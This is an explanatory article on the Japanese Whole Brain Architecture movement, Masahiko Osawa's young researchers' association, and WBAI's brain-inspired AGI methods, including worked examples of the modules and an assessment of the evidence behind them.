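# Masahiko Osawa and the Whole Brain Architecture young researchers' association

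## What was the Whole Brain Architecture movement that Osawa joined?

Masahiko Osawa (大澤正彦) is a Japanese AI researcher at Nihon University who aims to build Doraemon, the robot cat from the manga. As an undergraduate at Keio University, he founded 全脳アーキテクチャ若手の会, the young researchers' association of a movement to build a general artificial intelligence modeled on the structure of the human brain. Two other scholars have similar names: Hirotaka Osawa (大澤博隆), who also studies how people interact with robots, and the sociologist Masachi Osawa (大澤真幸).

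The movement grew out of conversations in the summer of 2013 between Yuji Ichisugi, Yutaka Matsuo and Hiroshi Yamakawa. In a Dentsu-ho interview, *人工知能が人類を超える時、 何が起きるのか* (2015), Yamakawa recalled that progress in deep learning and neuroscience had led the three to discuss whether a brain-like AI was feasible. Their plan became the whole brain architecture (WBA) approach, which aims to build human-like artificial general intelligence by making machine-learning modules that correspond to parts of the brain and connecting them as the brain does.

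### The goal and the hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, as a human can. Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014), in *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence*, contrast it with "narrow AI", which behaves intelligently in a single setting. They write that the founders of AI research wanted something close to human intelligence, but most of the field turned to narrow systems because this was far harder than the founders had expected. Interest in AGI revived after 2000, and an international conference on AGI has met every year since 2008.

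In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) argues for copying the brain because engineers can combine learning mechanisms in far too many ways to search through them all. The brain is one combination that already works, so keeping to designs that resemble it shrinks the search. Yamakawa wanted only a coarse guide to which parts the brain has and how they connect, whereas people who simulate whole brains try to reproduce the physical behaviour of neurons.

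*Design and Development of a Generic Software Platform for Cognitive Computing*, a 2015 conference paper by Takahashi, Itaya and colleagues, including Yamakawa, states the central hypothesis. It proposes that the brain works by combining, in a particular way, machine learners that each have a well-defined function. It concludes that engineers can build a general-purpose intelligent machine with human ability or more by combining artificial learners in imitation of the brain. The paper openly acknowledges that this assumes a lot, and it identifies three assumptions.

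One is that the brain has modules. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, contains about 2 × 10⁸ microcolumns (small vertical groups of neurons), each with some 6 × 10⁴ connections. If those connections ran at random, almost every column would lie within two steps of every other, because two steps could reach (6 × 10⁴)² = 3.6 × 10⁹ columns, many times more than exist. Anatomists do find distinct units at several levels, from whole organs such as the hippocampus down to regions inside them, but this does not prove that the units compute separately.

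Even if there are modules, programmers must also be able to write each one as a learning algorithm without listing every neuron and connection. Takahashi and colleagues say it is far from obvious that this is possible. They add that researchers must know all the necessary algorithms by the time the architecture is complete.

The remaining assumption is that learners in combination can do what none of them does alone. Takahashi and colleagues pointed to programs that captioned photographs, in which one neural network analysed the image and passed its output to a second, which wrote the sentence. These programs combined two modules, and the researchers wanted many more demonstrations, preferably with three or more modules in a brain-like arrangement. In 2015 the hypothesis was a research programme with very little direct evidence.

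### Building the modules and joining them

At the study group's second meeting Ichisugi showed which learning method he would try for each part of the brain. The slides, Ichisugi (2014), in *大脳皮質と Deep Learning* ("The neocortex and deep learning"), include these pairings:

| Part of the brain | Candidate learning method | What it would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Unsupervised learning, for instance Bayesian networks (graphs of variables and the probabilities that link them) | Finding and recognising patterns |
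| Basal ganglia | Reinforcement learning (learning from reward) | Choosing actions |
| Hippocampus | Auto-associative network | Recalling a whole memory from a fragment |
| Amygdala | Reinforcement learning | Emotion, which sets the aims of the whole system |
| Cerebellum | Perceptron (a simple neural network) and others | Smooth movement |

He was less sure about the higher areas of the neocortex. The entries for the prefrontal and language areas on the same slide have question marks after them.

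Takahashi's team wrote a platform called BriCA to connect such modules. Each module has input ports, output ports and an internal state. A scheduler runs the module at set intervals. The module reads its inputs, computes new outputs and a new state using only those inputs and its old state, and writes the outputs where the next module can read them. Modules exchange lists of numbers, by analogy with the firing rates of neurons. Because modules connect only through their ports, one developer could replace another's hippocampus module without rewriting the rest. In a modest first trial, the team moved an agent architecture that Yamakawa had published in 1998 onto the platform and gave it a maze to explore.

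*Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence*, a conference paper (Ichisugi, 2014), describes the basal ganglia as a general decision device and the hippocampus as a general associative memory, roughly like a computer's processor and its memory. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how two such modules could share a task. A robot has to fetch bread from one of two cupboards.

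The hippocampus module has stored yesterday's episode: kitchen, bread, left cupboard. Today it receives only "kitchen" and "bread", completes the pattern, and sends out "left cupboard". The basal ganglia module treats this recollection, together with the present scene, as its state *s*. For each possible action *a* it holds a learned value Q(*s*, *a*), the reward it expects from that action: say 0.8 for opening the left cupboard and 0.1 for the right. The robot opens the left one. Somebody has moved the bread, so the reward *r* is 0, and the module corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, here a tenth:

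Q ← Q + 0.1 × (*r* − Q) = 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.72

The value hardly changes, and it shouldn't, because looking where one remembers the bread is still a good habit. The robot then finds the bread on the right, and the hippocampus module stores that episode at once. Tomorrow the module will output "right cupboard", so the decision will start from a different state. The robot needs both modules, because it couldn't choose what to do with the memory alone, and with only the decision module it would need many failures to unlearn the left cupboard every time the bread moved. Yamakawa proposes that the error term corresponds to the dopamine signal in the basal ganglia. WBAI, the non-profit he chairs, later developed the Brain Reference Architecture, a standard format for such correspondences.

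### Why 2013?

Most of the science in the table was old by then. Ichisugi thought that usable, if incomplete, models of the brain's main organs already existed and that it was time to work on the links between them. The neocortex had been the weak point, but deep learning seemed to solve that problem.

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. In a network that recognises faces, the lower layers come to respond to edges, the middle ones to parts such as eyes, and the upper ones to whole faces, without a programmer specifying any of these features. In a later lecture, *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ*, Yamakawa called this a working model of the neocortex and said that the lack of one had blocked the whole approach. He often distinguished "adult" from "child" AI. Adults can explain how they do arithmetic or follow an argument, so programmers could code these abilities decades ago. Nobody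 can explain how a small child recognises a dog, so a machine must learn to do this from data. Deep learning made both kinds of AI available, and the next job was to connect them.

The anatomy of the neocortex was another reason for hope. Its roughly fifty areas handle functions as different as vision, movement and language, yet their circuitry is nearly uniform, so a single good algorithm might be able to perform many of those functions.

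Some in the movement claimed more than the evidence supported. Takahashi and colleagues wrote in 2015 that deep learning had essentially solved the basic problems of AI and removed the largest obstacle to human-level AGI. The problems they named included the frame problem (how to pick out what is relevant to a decision without taking impractically long) and symbol grounding (how symbols get their meaning from the world). Only a year earlier, Arakawa and Yamakawa, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, had listed both among the challenges still facing AGI.

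Ichisugi argued more carefully and on different grounds. He thought the brain's advantage lay in prior knowledge about the world that evolution had built into it, and that engineers could recover this knowledge area by area. He rejected the common view that the brain owes its power to some undiscovered principle of information processing. In the paper on feasibility he called this view a modern vitalism, because the successful models in computational neuroscience were all ordinary programs. He also warned his audience that simply copying the brain would probably not give good performance. Results from his own neocortex model, a Bayesian network called BESOM, supported this warning. In January 2014 it classified handwritten digits with about 92 per cent accuracy, compared with the 88 per cent he quoted for a simple linear classifier and over 99 per cent for the best systems.

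### The study group

Yamakawa dates the first open meeting to 19 December 2013 in *Full Transcript* (2017), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. About 100 people came, according to Ichisugi's retrospective in *第37回 全脳アーキテクチャ勉強会*, and the three organisers were the speakers.

They had different backgrounds. Ichisugi, of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), had worked on programming languages early in his career and moved to brain research in 2005. He wanted robots as intelligent as people to raise productivity, and he saw studying the brain as a short cut to building them. In March 2013 he gave a talk titled *脳は計算機科学者に解明されるのを待っている* ("The brain is waiting for computer scientists to figure it out") (Ichisugi, 2013). Matsuo, of the University of Tokyo, had that year co-written the introduction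 to a series of deep learning tutorials in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

Yamakawa was then at Fujitsu Laboratories. He had written his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning in 1992 and had tried during the 1990s to build layered networks that form their own internal representations, but could not then combine the two into one learning system. His 2014 conference survey with Arakawa and Ichise describes the method he was advocating in this period, "theory-guided neurocomputing". A researcher starts from a computation that AI lacks, looks for the brain circuit that seems to perform it, and studies that circuit to find a new algorithm. Yamakawa's candidate circuit was the hippocampus, which he thought might hold the answer to the frame problem. Ichisugi started from the brain instead, aiming to interpret every organ in it as the simplest learner that would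 suffice and then connect them all. Arakawa and colleagues report that the study group pursued both approaches.

Attendance rose to about 250 at the second meeting, on 30 January 2014. A vision scientist and an engineer from the start-up Preferred Infrastructure spoke alongside Ichisugi, and Yamakawa chaired a panel whose topics included what deep learning still could not do. Ichisugi asked the audience whether they would like to be pioneers in the field, and showed a roadmap that he labelled a draft. It centred on a model of the neocortex, to which researchers would add the basal ganglia, hippocampus, cerebellum, amygdala and language areas. The applications ranged from pattern recognition through robot control and simple labour to advanced language processing. The time axis was marked 2013, 2020 and a question mark.

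Language processing advanced before researchers had modelled the rest of the brain. By 2021 Yamakawa himself was describing OpenAI's language models as remarkable, and OpenAI had not built them by combining models of brain organs.

Later meetings covered the hippocampus, decision-making, emotion and the learning of sequences one by one. Nobuo Kawakami, chairman of the internet company Dwango, attended the third meeting, in April 2014. His visit led to the Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which opened that October with Yamakawa as its director.

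In May 2015, after about eighteen months of meetings, Ichisugi assessed the project's prospects in another set of slides, *全脳アーキテクチャと大脳皮質モデル BESOM の実用化研究の構想* (Ichisugi, 2015). His personal impression was that there was no major obstacle to imitating the architecture of the whole brain. The largest bottleneck was still the neocortex model, so he planned to spend the next two years on BESOM and hoped for results that could lead to practical use in five to ten years. Another slide described a society in which everyone lives like an aristocrat, with a robot doctor, tutor and lawyer, provided that wealth is fairly shared and resources suffice. Beside it he wrote "20–30 years?". He presented these views as hunches. Ichisugi later listed what had changed in the group's first ten years, including that hardly anyone still claimed AGI was impossible.

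### From seminar to non-profit

The organisers also worried about the risks of their work. Ichisugi wrote in 2014 that an artificial brain would have no natural lifespan and could easily copy and modify itself. He regarded highly intelligent robots as potential weapons and wanted rules for their development, manufacture and possession, while Yamakawa emphasised openness.

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) was founded in August 2015, according to the book chapter *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2016), but in the Dentsu-ho interview, published on 17 August, Yamakawa still spoke of setting it up that autumn. He became its chair, with Matsuo and Koichi Takahashi of the research institute RIKEN as vice-chairs. Its stated mission is "to promote the open development of whole brain architecture", and its vision is a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity. The founders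 wanted human-friendly AGI to be a public good. The discussions that led to WBAI also settled the wording of the approach, which is to create human-like AGI "by learning from the architecture of the entire brain".

Yamakawa gave the Future of Life Institute two reasons for modeling such a project on the brain. The first was that a machine that thinks somewhat as people do should be easier to understand and to align with human values. The second was that if many developers contribute parts to one shared architecture, no single company can easily monopolize it. He had already conceded to Dentsu-ho that the first benefit might not last, because once AI systems begin to design their own successors, those successors will not necessarily remain brain-like.

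The work was also difficult in practice because few people both know neuroscience thoroughly and can write software. The study group's stated purpose was to bring together and train people across AI, neuroscience and cognitive science. Osawa's association, which Yamakawa dates to August 2014, was a year old when WBAI began.

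## How did Osawa found the young researchers' association, and what did it do?

Osawa founded the association in the summer of 2014, during the fourth year of his degree at Keio University. Yamakawa also dates the founding to that summer, in August. Most other details come from interviews Osawa gave about a decade later. The fullest is *日本が世界に誇る「HAI」のテクノロジーで人に寄り添う「ドラえもんを本気でつくる」* (2026), in Keio's magazine 塾. The later English version, Keio University's *Building a Truly Caring Doraemon Through Japan’s World-Leading HAI Technology*, differs from the Japanese on two points that matter for the founding.

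### From a private wish to a shared project

Osawa told 塾 that he already wanted to build Doraemon before he started elementary school, but that he does not know why and any reason he gave now would be an adult's invention. In 2023 he told the magazine *Ad Studies* that, according to his mother, he first said "Doraemon" at two and sang the Doraemon song at three, on his first visit to a karaoke room. In the summer of his fourth year at elementary school, he built a robot at a seminar at the Shibaura Institute of Technology. He steered it so badly that it kept losing its fights, so he decided it should move by itself. That led him to electronics and later to programming.

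Adults laughed when Osawa told them about Doraemon. Some wished him luck, but he could tell they didn't mean it. He began to hide the ambition and for a time tried to forget that he liked Doraemon. He says that it was, more accurately, a dream he couldn't forget than one he held on to.

Osawa was at first by far the weakest student at the technical high school attached to the Tokyo Institute of Technology. He was ashamed and stayed away from his grandfather, who then died suddenly. Osawa started to work much harder, and his classmates studied with him, dividing up the exam preparation. He finished top of his year in information systems.

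He still expected to build Doraemon alone. He told 塾 that this changed when he entered Keio, where most of the science students also cared about sport, music and going out. According to *Ad Studies*, he went to karaoke with other new students and watched everyone get excited about songs he had never heard. Everybody loves Doraemon, and Osawa began to doubt that people would accept one made by someone whose tastes and values were so far from theirs.

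He responded by avoiding science and technology, apart from his required courses, until the end of his third year. He joined student clubs, volunteered with children and worked in a department store. He wanted to become an ordinary student and learn how other people lived. In his fourth year he joined a laboratory, returned to technical work and began saying openly that he wanted to build Doraemon.

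He also had a practical reason to look for collaborators. In tourism.jp's *We Ask AI Researcher Mr. Masahiko Osawa What Travel Will Look Like* (2025), he explained that the project needed artificial intelligence, cognitive science and neuroscience as well as programming. He couldn't learn all of it himself, so he began to study how organisations work. The WBA movement also needed more expertise than one person could acquire.

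Osawa has given differing accounts of how he came to value cooperation. In the Keio interview, he said his view turned "180 degrees" at university. In *Ad Studies*, he described a gradual change that owed something to his high school friends. He told tourism.jp that he had at first wanted to be the cleverest and to beat everyone, and that he had moved towards cooperation over the past ten years, which would put much of the change after the founding. He also gave different reasons for choosing Keio. He told *塾* that he had missed the internal recommendation for the Tokyo Institute of Technology, but in *Ad Studies* he said that he had reconsidered and gone looking for new people to meet. These differences don't cast doubt on the founding itself, but they make it hard to tell how far Osawa already believed in working with others when he founded the association and how far he came to believe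 in it by running the group.

### Did the talks come before the founding?

Osawa says that talks by Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, and Yamakawa at an AI symposium at Keio greatly inspired him. The Japanese text places the talks in his undergraduate years, before his visits to the WBA study group and the founding of the association. This order suggests that the talks helped lead to the founding.

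The dates of the surrounding events help to decide between the two versions. In the English version, Osawa heard the talks in the first year of his master's course. He graduated in 2015 and the Japanese academic year starts in April, so the talks would have come at least seven months after the founding.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | The WBA study group holds its first open meeting |
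| April 2014 | Osawa starts his fourth year and joins a laboratory |
| Summer 2014 | Osawa founds the association |
| October 2014 | The Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory opens, with Yamakawa as director |
| April 2015 | Osawa starts his master's course |
| April 2016 | Osawa starts his second master's year and joins Michita Imai's laboratory |

The 2023 interview supports the English version, because Osawa recalled in it that the symposium took place around the time he started his master's course. Yamakawa's job supports it too, since both Keio texts describe him as director of the Dwango laboratory at the time, and that laboratory did not open until October 2014. Osawa was an undergraduate until March 2015, so even if the Japanese text is right about the year, the talks came after the founding. A programme from the symposium would give the exact date, but on the present evidence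 the talks did not prompt Osawa to start the association.

The symposium influenced what Osawa studied next. As an undergraduate he worked in a deep learning laboratory. He looked down on the laboratory for human-agent interaction (HAI), the study of systems in which people work or live with robots or software agents, because he thought its members were playing with toy robots that had nothing to do with intelligence. At the symposium he heard Imai, a Keio professor, speak on interaction and intelligence, and began to suspect that interaction was the essence of intelligence. He later moved to Imai's laboratory and stayed until he finished his doctorate. So when he founded the association, he still thought of intelligence as something inside a computer or robot, which fitted the plan to assemble it from brain-like modules.

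The study group is much more likely to have been the immediate cause. Osawa met other people working on AI there and started the association mainly with its younger participants. He does not say which meeting he attended first. If he kept strictly to his rule about avoiding technology, he missed the meetings of December 2013 and January 2014 and had only about five months, from April 2014, to join the study group, find allies and start the association.

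### A separate organisation

The Keio texts also differ in how they describe the association's status. In the Japanese version, Osawa says only that he launched it with young members of the study group at its core. The English version calls it "an independent organization established separately from" the study group and translates its name as "Whole Brain Architecture Future Leaders".

The line about independence was probably added to the English text deliberately, though it could be a translator's gloss, and Keio University does not identify who added it. Other changes suggest that somebody revised the English with care. In the Japanese, Osawa thinks that the essence of the intelligence Doraemon needs lies in its *kokoro*, or heart. In the English, it is his "personal view" that what many people see as Doraemon-like intelligence "could be closely tied" to having one. The date of the talks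 also changed, and the new date agrees with what he had told *Ad Studies* three years earlier.

Outside evidence supports part of the claim. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (2019) says it was established in 2015, so the association cannot have begun as the non-profit's youth branch. This doesn't settle how the association was related to the study group, which was already running. *Ad Studies* credits Osawa with setting up the association, and in that interview he calls it the first community he made, but neither remark covers its formal status. Most likely, the association was a separate organisation that had its own founder and drew its first members from the study group's audience.

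The profile on tourism.jp goes further and says Osawa established "Whole Brain Architecture". This is a mistake, since the movement was already under way when Osawa returned to technical work. The profile probably left off the second half of the association's name.

### Who belonged to it

The Japanese name describes a group for *wakate*, people early in their careers. Members evidently didn't need a degree, as Osawa didn't have one yet when he founded it. He says the members included specialists in neuroscience, psychology and design as well as AI researchers. Including designers suited his own project, since he considers the design of a robot that people can love an important research topic. He does not give the proportions of each field, the names of his co-founders or any conditions for joining.

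The 2023 profile in *Ad Studies* describes the association as a community of about 2,500 people, and the tourism.jp profile of January 2025 gives 2,600. Either figure is about ten times the attendance at the study group's second meeting, but that was a single day. Neither profile explains what made someone a member, so the totals might include many people who signed up and seldom took part. The two figures are also rounded and too close together to show whether the association was still growing.

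Claims about the association's size relative to other AI communities have grown stronger with repetition. *Ad Studies* calls it *Nihon saidaikyū*, "among the largest in Japan", for an AI community. Osawa told the magazine that the community had grown to about 2,500 and that people had been kind enough to call it that "at the time". The English text on tourism.jp calls it Japan's largest artificial intelligence community. Osawa's wording is the safest, partly because it refers to the past.

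Osawa says little in his interviews about how the association made decisions or divided its work. When describing the research centre he now directs at Nihon University, he told tourism.jp that his strength is "followership". When someone proposes an idea, he says it is great and urges them to go ahead. He thinks the first person needs courage to speak, but the second person's encouragement turns the idea into something new. He said this came from experience, but he did not mention the association by name.

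### A meeting in 2019

The association also organised "interdisciplinary exchange meetings", where people from different disciplines could learn about each other's work. Takuma Seno spoke at the third meeting and posted his slides, *AIは教えてもらわなければ何もできないのか*, on 21 March 2019. In them he asked whether AI can do anything without being taught (Seno, 2019).

Seno introduced the Deep Q-Network, a 2015 program that learned to play video games by reinforcement learning. It estimates the value of each action, as the bread-fetching robot did, but with a deep neural network. Its reward comes from the game's score. Most real situations provide no score, so a machine that learns only from one would have nothing to prompt it to try anything.

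Seno turned to psychology for a way around this. A child who does homework because it is interesting has intrinsic motivation, while one who does it to avoid a scolding has extrinsic motivation. The Deep Q-Network has only extrinsic motivation, so an engineer has to work out how to give a program something like interest.

One answer in the slides is curiosity-driven exploration, a method that Deepak Pathak and colleagues published in 2017. The program predicts what will happen after each action, and its reward is the size of its error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot finds a switch it has never pressed. It predicts that a lamp will stay off, which it represents as 0. The lamp comes on, which counts as 1. If the reward is the square of the error, the robot receives

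(1 − 0)² = 1

After several presses it has learned to predict 0.9, and the reward falls to

(1 − 0.9)² = 0.01

The robot can now get more reward by trying something other than the switch. Nobody had to program it to investigate switches. Seno also described *Diversity Is All You Need*, a 2018 method that rewards a program for producing behaviours that differ from one another as much as possible.

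He then compared this with the brain. When something new happens, dopamine signals trigger learning in the basal ganglia and the hippocampus. According to the research Seno cited, these signals carry information about the novelty, help the brain acquire new skills and knowledge, and stop once it has learned them. The robot's reward for pressing the switch fades in much the same way. The comparison gives a neuroscientist and a programmer a specific question to discuss, though it does not prove that the brain computes a squared prediction error.

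The homework example suggests that Seno did not expect everyone to know reinforcement learning. The talk covered a psychological distinction, three machine-learning methods and a theory about dopamine, a sensible range for members from such different fields.

### How long Osawa led it

The slides show that the association was active in March 2019, more than four years after its founding and a year before Osawa finished his doctorate. He became an assistant professor at Nihon University in April 2020 and head of its new research centre that December. Osawa does not mention a handover or name a successor in the Keio, *Ad Studies* or tourism.jp interviews, though this would have been a natural time to hand over a group for young researchers.

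The tourism.jp profile lists Osawa as representative, until March 2020, of a separate young people's group that he had set up within the Japanese Cognitive Science Society. That date does not show when he stopped leading the Whole Brain Architecture young researchers' association.

It is also unclear whether the association still meets. The tourism.jp profile mentions its 2,600 members but describes no recent activity, and in 2023 Osawa was already describing its growth in the past tense.

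## How was the association tied to Yamakawa and WBAI, and what did it add to AGI research in Japan?

Osawa's research is the best-documented link between the association and WBAI. He wrote papers with Yamakawa, who credits him with helping to develop WBAI's method for turning knowledge of the brain into software. There is far less evidence that the two organisations worked together, or that other members made careers in the field.

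### Two organisations, some of the same people

The association began a year before WBAI, and Keio, in its English text, calls it independent of the study group. The study group had a working link to WBAI. Yamakawa, in *[Call for Participants] 1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, named the study group's executive committee as the team running that event in July 2024. He gave the association no role there or in the announcement of the second workshop seven months later. The association may have stopped meeting by then, so the announcements are weak evidence about its busier years. It remains unknown whether the association ever shared officers, money or events with WBAI.

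The two did appeal to similar people. According to Hokkaido University's *Student Awards* (2015), Takeshi Itoh, a fifth-year medical student, won the WBAI award at the Whole Brain Architecture Hackathon in September 2015. His theme was curiosity-driven exploration using place cells, the neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Osawa's association also combined brain science and programming, but Hokkaido University does not mention the association, and Itoh may have had no connection to it.

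Osawa's personal tie to Yamakawa is clearer. The talk that inspired him probably came after he had founded the association, but by 2016 the two were writing papers together. At the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, Yamakawa (2018) opened a session, followed by Osawa and then Koichi Takahashi, WBAI's vice-chair.

Osawa may also have held a position at Yamakawa's laboratory, the Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The publisher's page for *Whole Brain Architecture Approach Is a Feasible Way* (Yamakawa, Osawa and Matsuo, 2016) lists all three authors there. This is weak evidence, because Matsuo was at the University of Tokyo. The Asia Pacific Neural Network Society's conference programme lists Matsuo at Tokyo and Osawa at Keio for the same paper.

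### Papers on memory and general intelligence

The three authors started from Yamakawa's view that deep learning had supplied the "child" kind of AI. They thought specialised systems were becoming feasible for tasks that did not need a high-level understanding of language. The main ability still missing was solving new problems by combining knowledge learned elsewhere. They proposed to look for it in the mesoscopic connectome, the map of connections between groups of neurons.

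Osawa had started modelling the brain without Yamakawa. Osawa and Hagiwara's *Proposal of a Memory Model using Deep Learning* combined deep learning with associative memory to imitate the path from the hippocampus to the neocortex. Yamakawa had also singled out the hippocampus, and the two soon wrote a paper together. *Extended Models of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Focused on Structure of Hippocampus* (Osawa, Imai and Yamakawa, 2016) took a simple two-layer network that learns regularities in data and extended it to reflect two unusual features of the hippocampus. One part, the dentate gyrus, grows new neurons, and another, CA3, has neurons that send signals back to one another. Neuroscientists often credit those loops with completing a memory from a fragment, which is the function Ichisugi's table lists for the hippocampus.

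### From brain data to software

Few people know both neuroscience and programming, so WBAI uses a method called Brain Reference Architecture (BRA)-driven development, which Yamakawa described in his 2021 paper. Neuroscientists write a specification in the BRA format, and programmers build from it without having to read the neuroscience themselves.

The work begins with neuroscientists drawing a graph of the brain's anatomy, in which each node is a circuit and each arrow is a bundle of nerve fibres carrying signals one way. The smallest node they normally use is a local population of neurons of the same type, because such a population can represent one variable in a program. Yamakawa considers whole organs too coarse a guide to behaviour, while the chemistry inside neurons would add detail and computation for little benefit. Data on the human brain are incomplete, so the graph relies mainly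 on human anatomy for the neocortex and often on data from monkeys and rodents for the rest.

The graph shows where signals go but not what they are for. To work that out, researchers choose a region and the overall job it seems to do. They list as many ways as they can to divide that job among the region's circuits, then reject any that conflict with the anatomy or with findings from psychology, evolution or development. They draw what remains as a functional diagram, with a box for each computation and labelled arrows for the data that pass between them.

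In Yamakawa's diagram of the bread-fetching robot's basal ganglia module, for example, a circuit in the striatum calculates the value of each action. Another, in the substantia nigra, calculates the error in the predicted reward, and its dopamine signal becomes the error variable in the program. The researchers would reject a rival diagram that sent this error along a route with no nerve fibres.

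Programmers then build the boxes, starting with simple hand-written rules in each one and checking that the whole system runs. They then gradually replace the rules with learning modules, because a system with several learners quickly becomes hard to control. They test how closely the program resembles the brain by checking whether its connections match the graph, whether each part becomes active at the right time, and how well the whole system performs. They could also disable one part and compare the failure with the symptoms of a patient with damage in the same place.

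A final stage, still only planned in 2021, would merge programs written for different tasks. If two programs each contained a module for the same brain circuit, developers could keep the one that matches the brain more closely or write a new module that does both jobs. Yamakawa is relying on this stage to make the system general, since a system built for one task cannot easily use its knowledge in another.

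Researchers usually find out what a circuit does by looking for neural activity that tracks something in the outside world, as the activity of place cells does, but this works in only a few regions. Yamakawa's procedure needs only the anatomy and a guess at the overall function, so it can cover almost the whole brain. Its weak point is the functional diagram, because nothing guarantees that the brain divides the work the way the diagram does. Yamakawa therefore calls the diagrams hypothetical, and the database can hold ones that contradict each other.

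Yamakawa thanks Osawa and ten others for cooperation in developing the methodology, and a separate group for advancing the procedure that produces the functional diagrams. He does not specify what Osawa did, so it is fair to say that Osawa helped develop BRA-driven development, but not that he co-invented it.

Results from the method were modest at that stage. The first diagram made with it identified a site in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that could keep track of an animal's position by adding up its movements. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2021) added a step that turns the diagrams into probabilistic models for robots. It also described robots that had learned the names of objects and places from people. Its main prototype followed an older hypothesis about how the cortex, basal ganglia and cerebellum learn and did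 not use the BRA, so it is evidence that brain-like modules can learn together, but not that WBAI's specifications help.

### A model that waits for enough evidence

One of Osawa's own projects is a smaller example of brain-inspired design. Osawa, Ashihara and colleagues presented it to the AGI special interest group of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in *Arbitration of multiple learner and application of cognitive architecture using accumulator* (2016). Ashihara, Osawa and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Proposal of Hierarchical Derepression Model using Prefrontal Accumulator Model* (2017).

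They noticed that robots controlled by deep learning tend to act at every time step, even without a good reason. Some neuroscientists think neurons in the prefrontal cortex prevent this in animals by accumulating evidence and allowing an action only when the total passes a threshold. The team used the same rule to choose among several learning programs.

In the first test, three neural networks sorted photographs into ten categories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 1.2. The first network gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. Neither reaches the threshold, so the second network looks at the picture and gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. The total for "cat" is now

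0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3

which is enough, and the system answers "cat" without consulting the third network.

The best single network was right on 76.1 per cent of 10,000 test photographs. The best version of the accumulator, which discounted some of the evidence, reached 79.1 per cent, but simply averaging the three networks did slightly better, at 79.5 per cent. Ashihara and colleagues acknowledged that they could not claim an advantage over this standard method. Most of the gain therefore probably came from using several networks, not from the rule borrowed from the prefrontal cortex. The accumulator might save computing time on easy pictures, but they reported no measurement of that.

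They also had a simulated robot take penalty kicks. One module kept it still, another supplied reflexes and a third was a Deep Q-Network, the type of program that Seno later explained to the association. After 13 hours of training, a Deep Q-Network alone could score only from certain starting positions, whereas the combined system scored more often. The team gave no figures for this improvement and left measuring it for later work. The result is suggestive and fits the original aim better than the photographs do, since a robot benefits from waiting at the right moment.

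### What the association added

The association was one of several bodies that served Japanese researchers interested in AGI, and the others' work is easily mistaken for its own. The study group ran the open seminars, and Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that it had over 4,300 participants on Facebook. The special interest group gave researchers a place to present technical papers, including two of Osawa's in 2016. WBAI developed the BRA and gave prizes. It also helped translate the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for AI research, into Japanese, according to a WBAI text copied on the bookmarking site Hatena.

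The association's distinctive contribution was to give people early in their careers, from several disciplines, a place to meet. Seno's talk on curiosity is a good example of what it offered. If even a small part of the roughly 2,500 members took part regularly, the association would have introduced many young people to the subject. That is plausible, but there are no attendance figures or membership list available to support it. There is no sign that the association commissioned or funded any of the papers described above.

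Yuta Ashihara seems the most likely example of a member who went on to work for the movement. In 2017 he was at the University of Electro-Communications and XCompass Intelligence. By 2025 he was affiliated with the University of Tokyo, WBAI and Nihon University, and co-authored a talk at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues, 2025). His career connects Osawa's early collaborators, Osawa's present university and WBAI. But his membership in the association has not been confirmed, and he could have met Osawa through the special interest group or through their supervisors, who also co-authored the accumulator papers.

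Seno's membership is equally uncertain, since a group can invite outside speakers. Osawa is therefore the only person whose path from the association into research is well documented. The association may have helped many others, but its effect on their careers could not be established.

### WBAI in 2025 and 2026

WBAI is still active, and its recent work centres on the BRA. Yamakawa, in *[Call for Participation] The 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, invited researchers to share BRA data in February 2025, online and in Tokyo. He and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji organised a third workshop that November as part of an international conference on neural networks in Okinawa (ICONIP 2025, *2025 ICONIP Workshop*, 2025). The conference schedule also included a tutorial on designing brain-like AI software (ICONIP 2025, 2025).

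WBAI also gives an annual prize for work on brain-inspired AGI. The 2025 winners were Meysam Hashemi of Aix-Marseille University, who worked on computer models of individual patients' brains, and Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies natural intelligence using embodied agents and data from whole brains. Yamakawa (2026), in *[Deadline Extended] WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, invited nominations until the end of May and planned to present the award at WBAI's eleventh symposium, in the summer or autumn. The prize is 50,000 yen and has no age limit, so it does not replace the association's support for young researchers.

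The sum is small, and WBAI also received little support from the public. It ran a crowdfunding campaign with monthly payments from October 2022 to October 2025. In *2024年10月版WBAI研究開発進捗報告*, Yamakawa (2024) explained that he had not written a progress report for October because there were no supporters to read it. The campaign page later showed seven supporters. WBAI also had other sources of help, and Yamakawa's 2021 paper acknowledges support from Dwango and a government research grant.

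Some of the movement's work also continues outside WBAI. *Designing a brain-like AGI architecture that acquires control programs*, by Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues at AIST, describes a system centred on a set of learned rules that corresponds to the prefrontal cortex. The researchers have tested the individual components and expect to be able to combine them, but they have not yet taken this step, which the founders thought was due in 2013.

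### The case for brain-like AI now

The strongest AI of 2026 came from large language models, neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, and not from the WBA approach. In 2016, Yamakawa, Osawa and Matsuo saw specialised systems coming within reach but treated a high-level understanding of language as beyond such systems. Training on language nevertheless proved to be the faster route. WBAI's original argument that imitating the brain would speed up the search for AGI is now much weaker.

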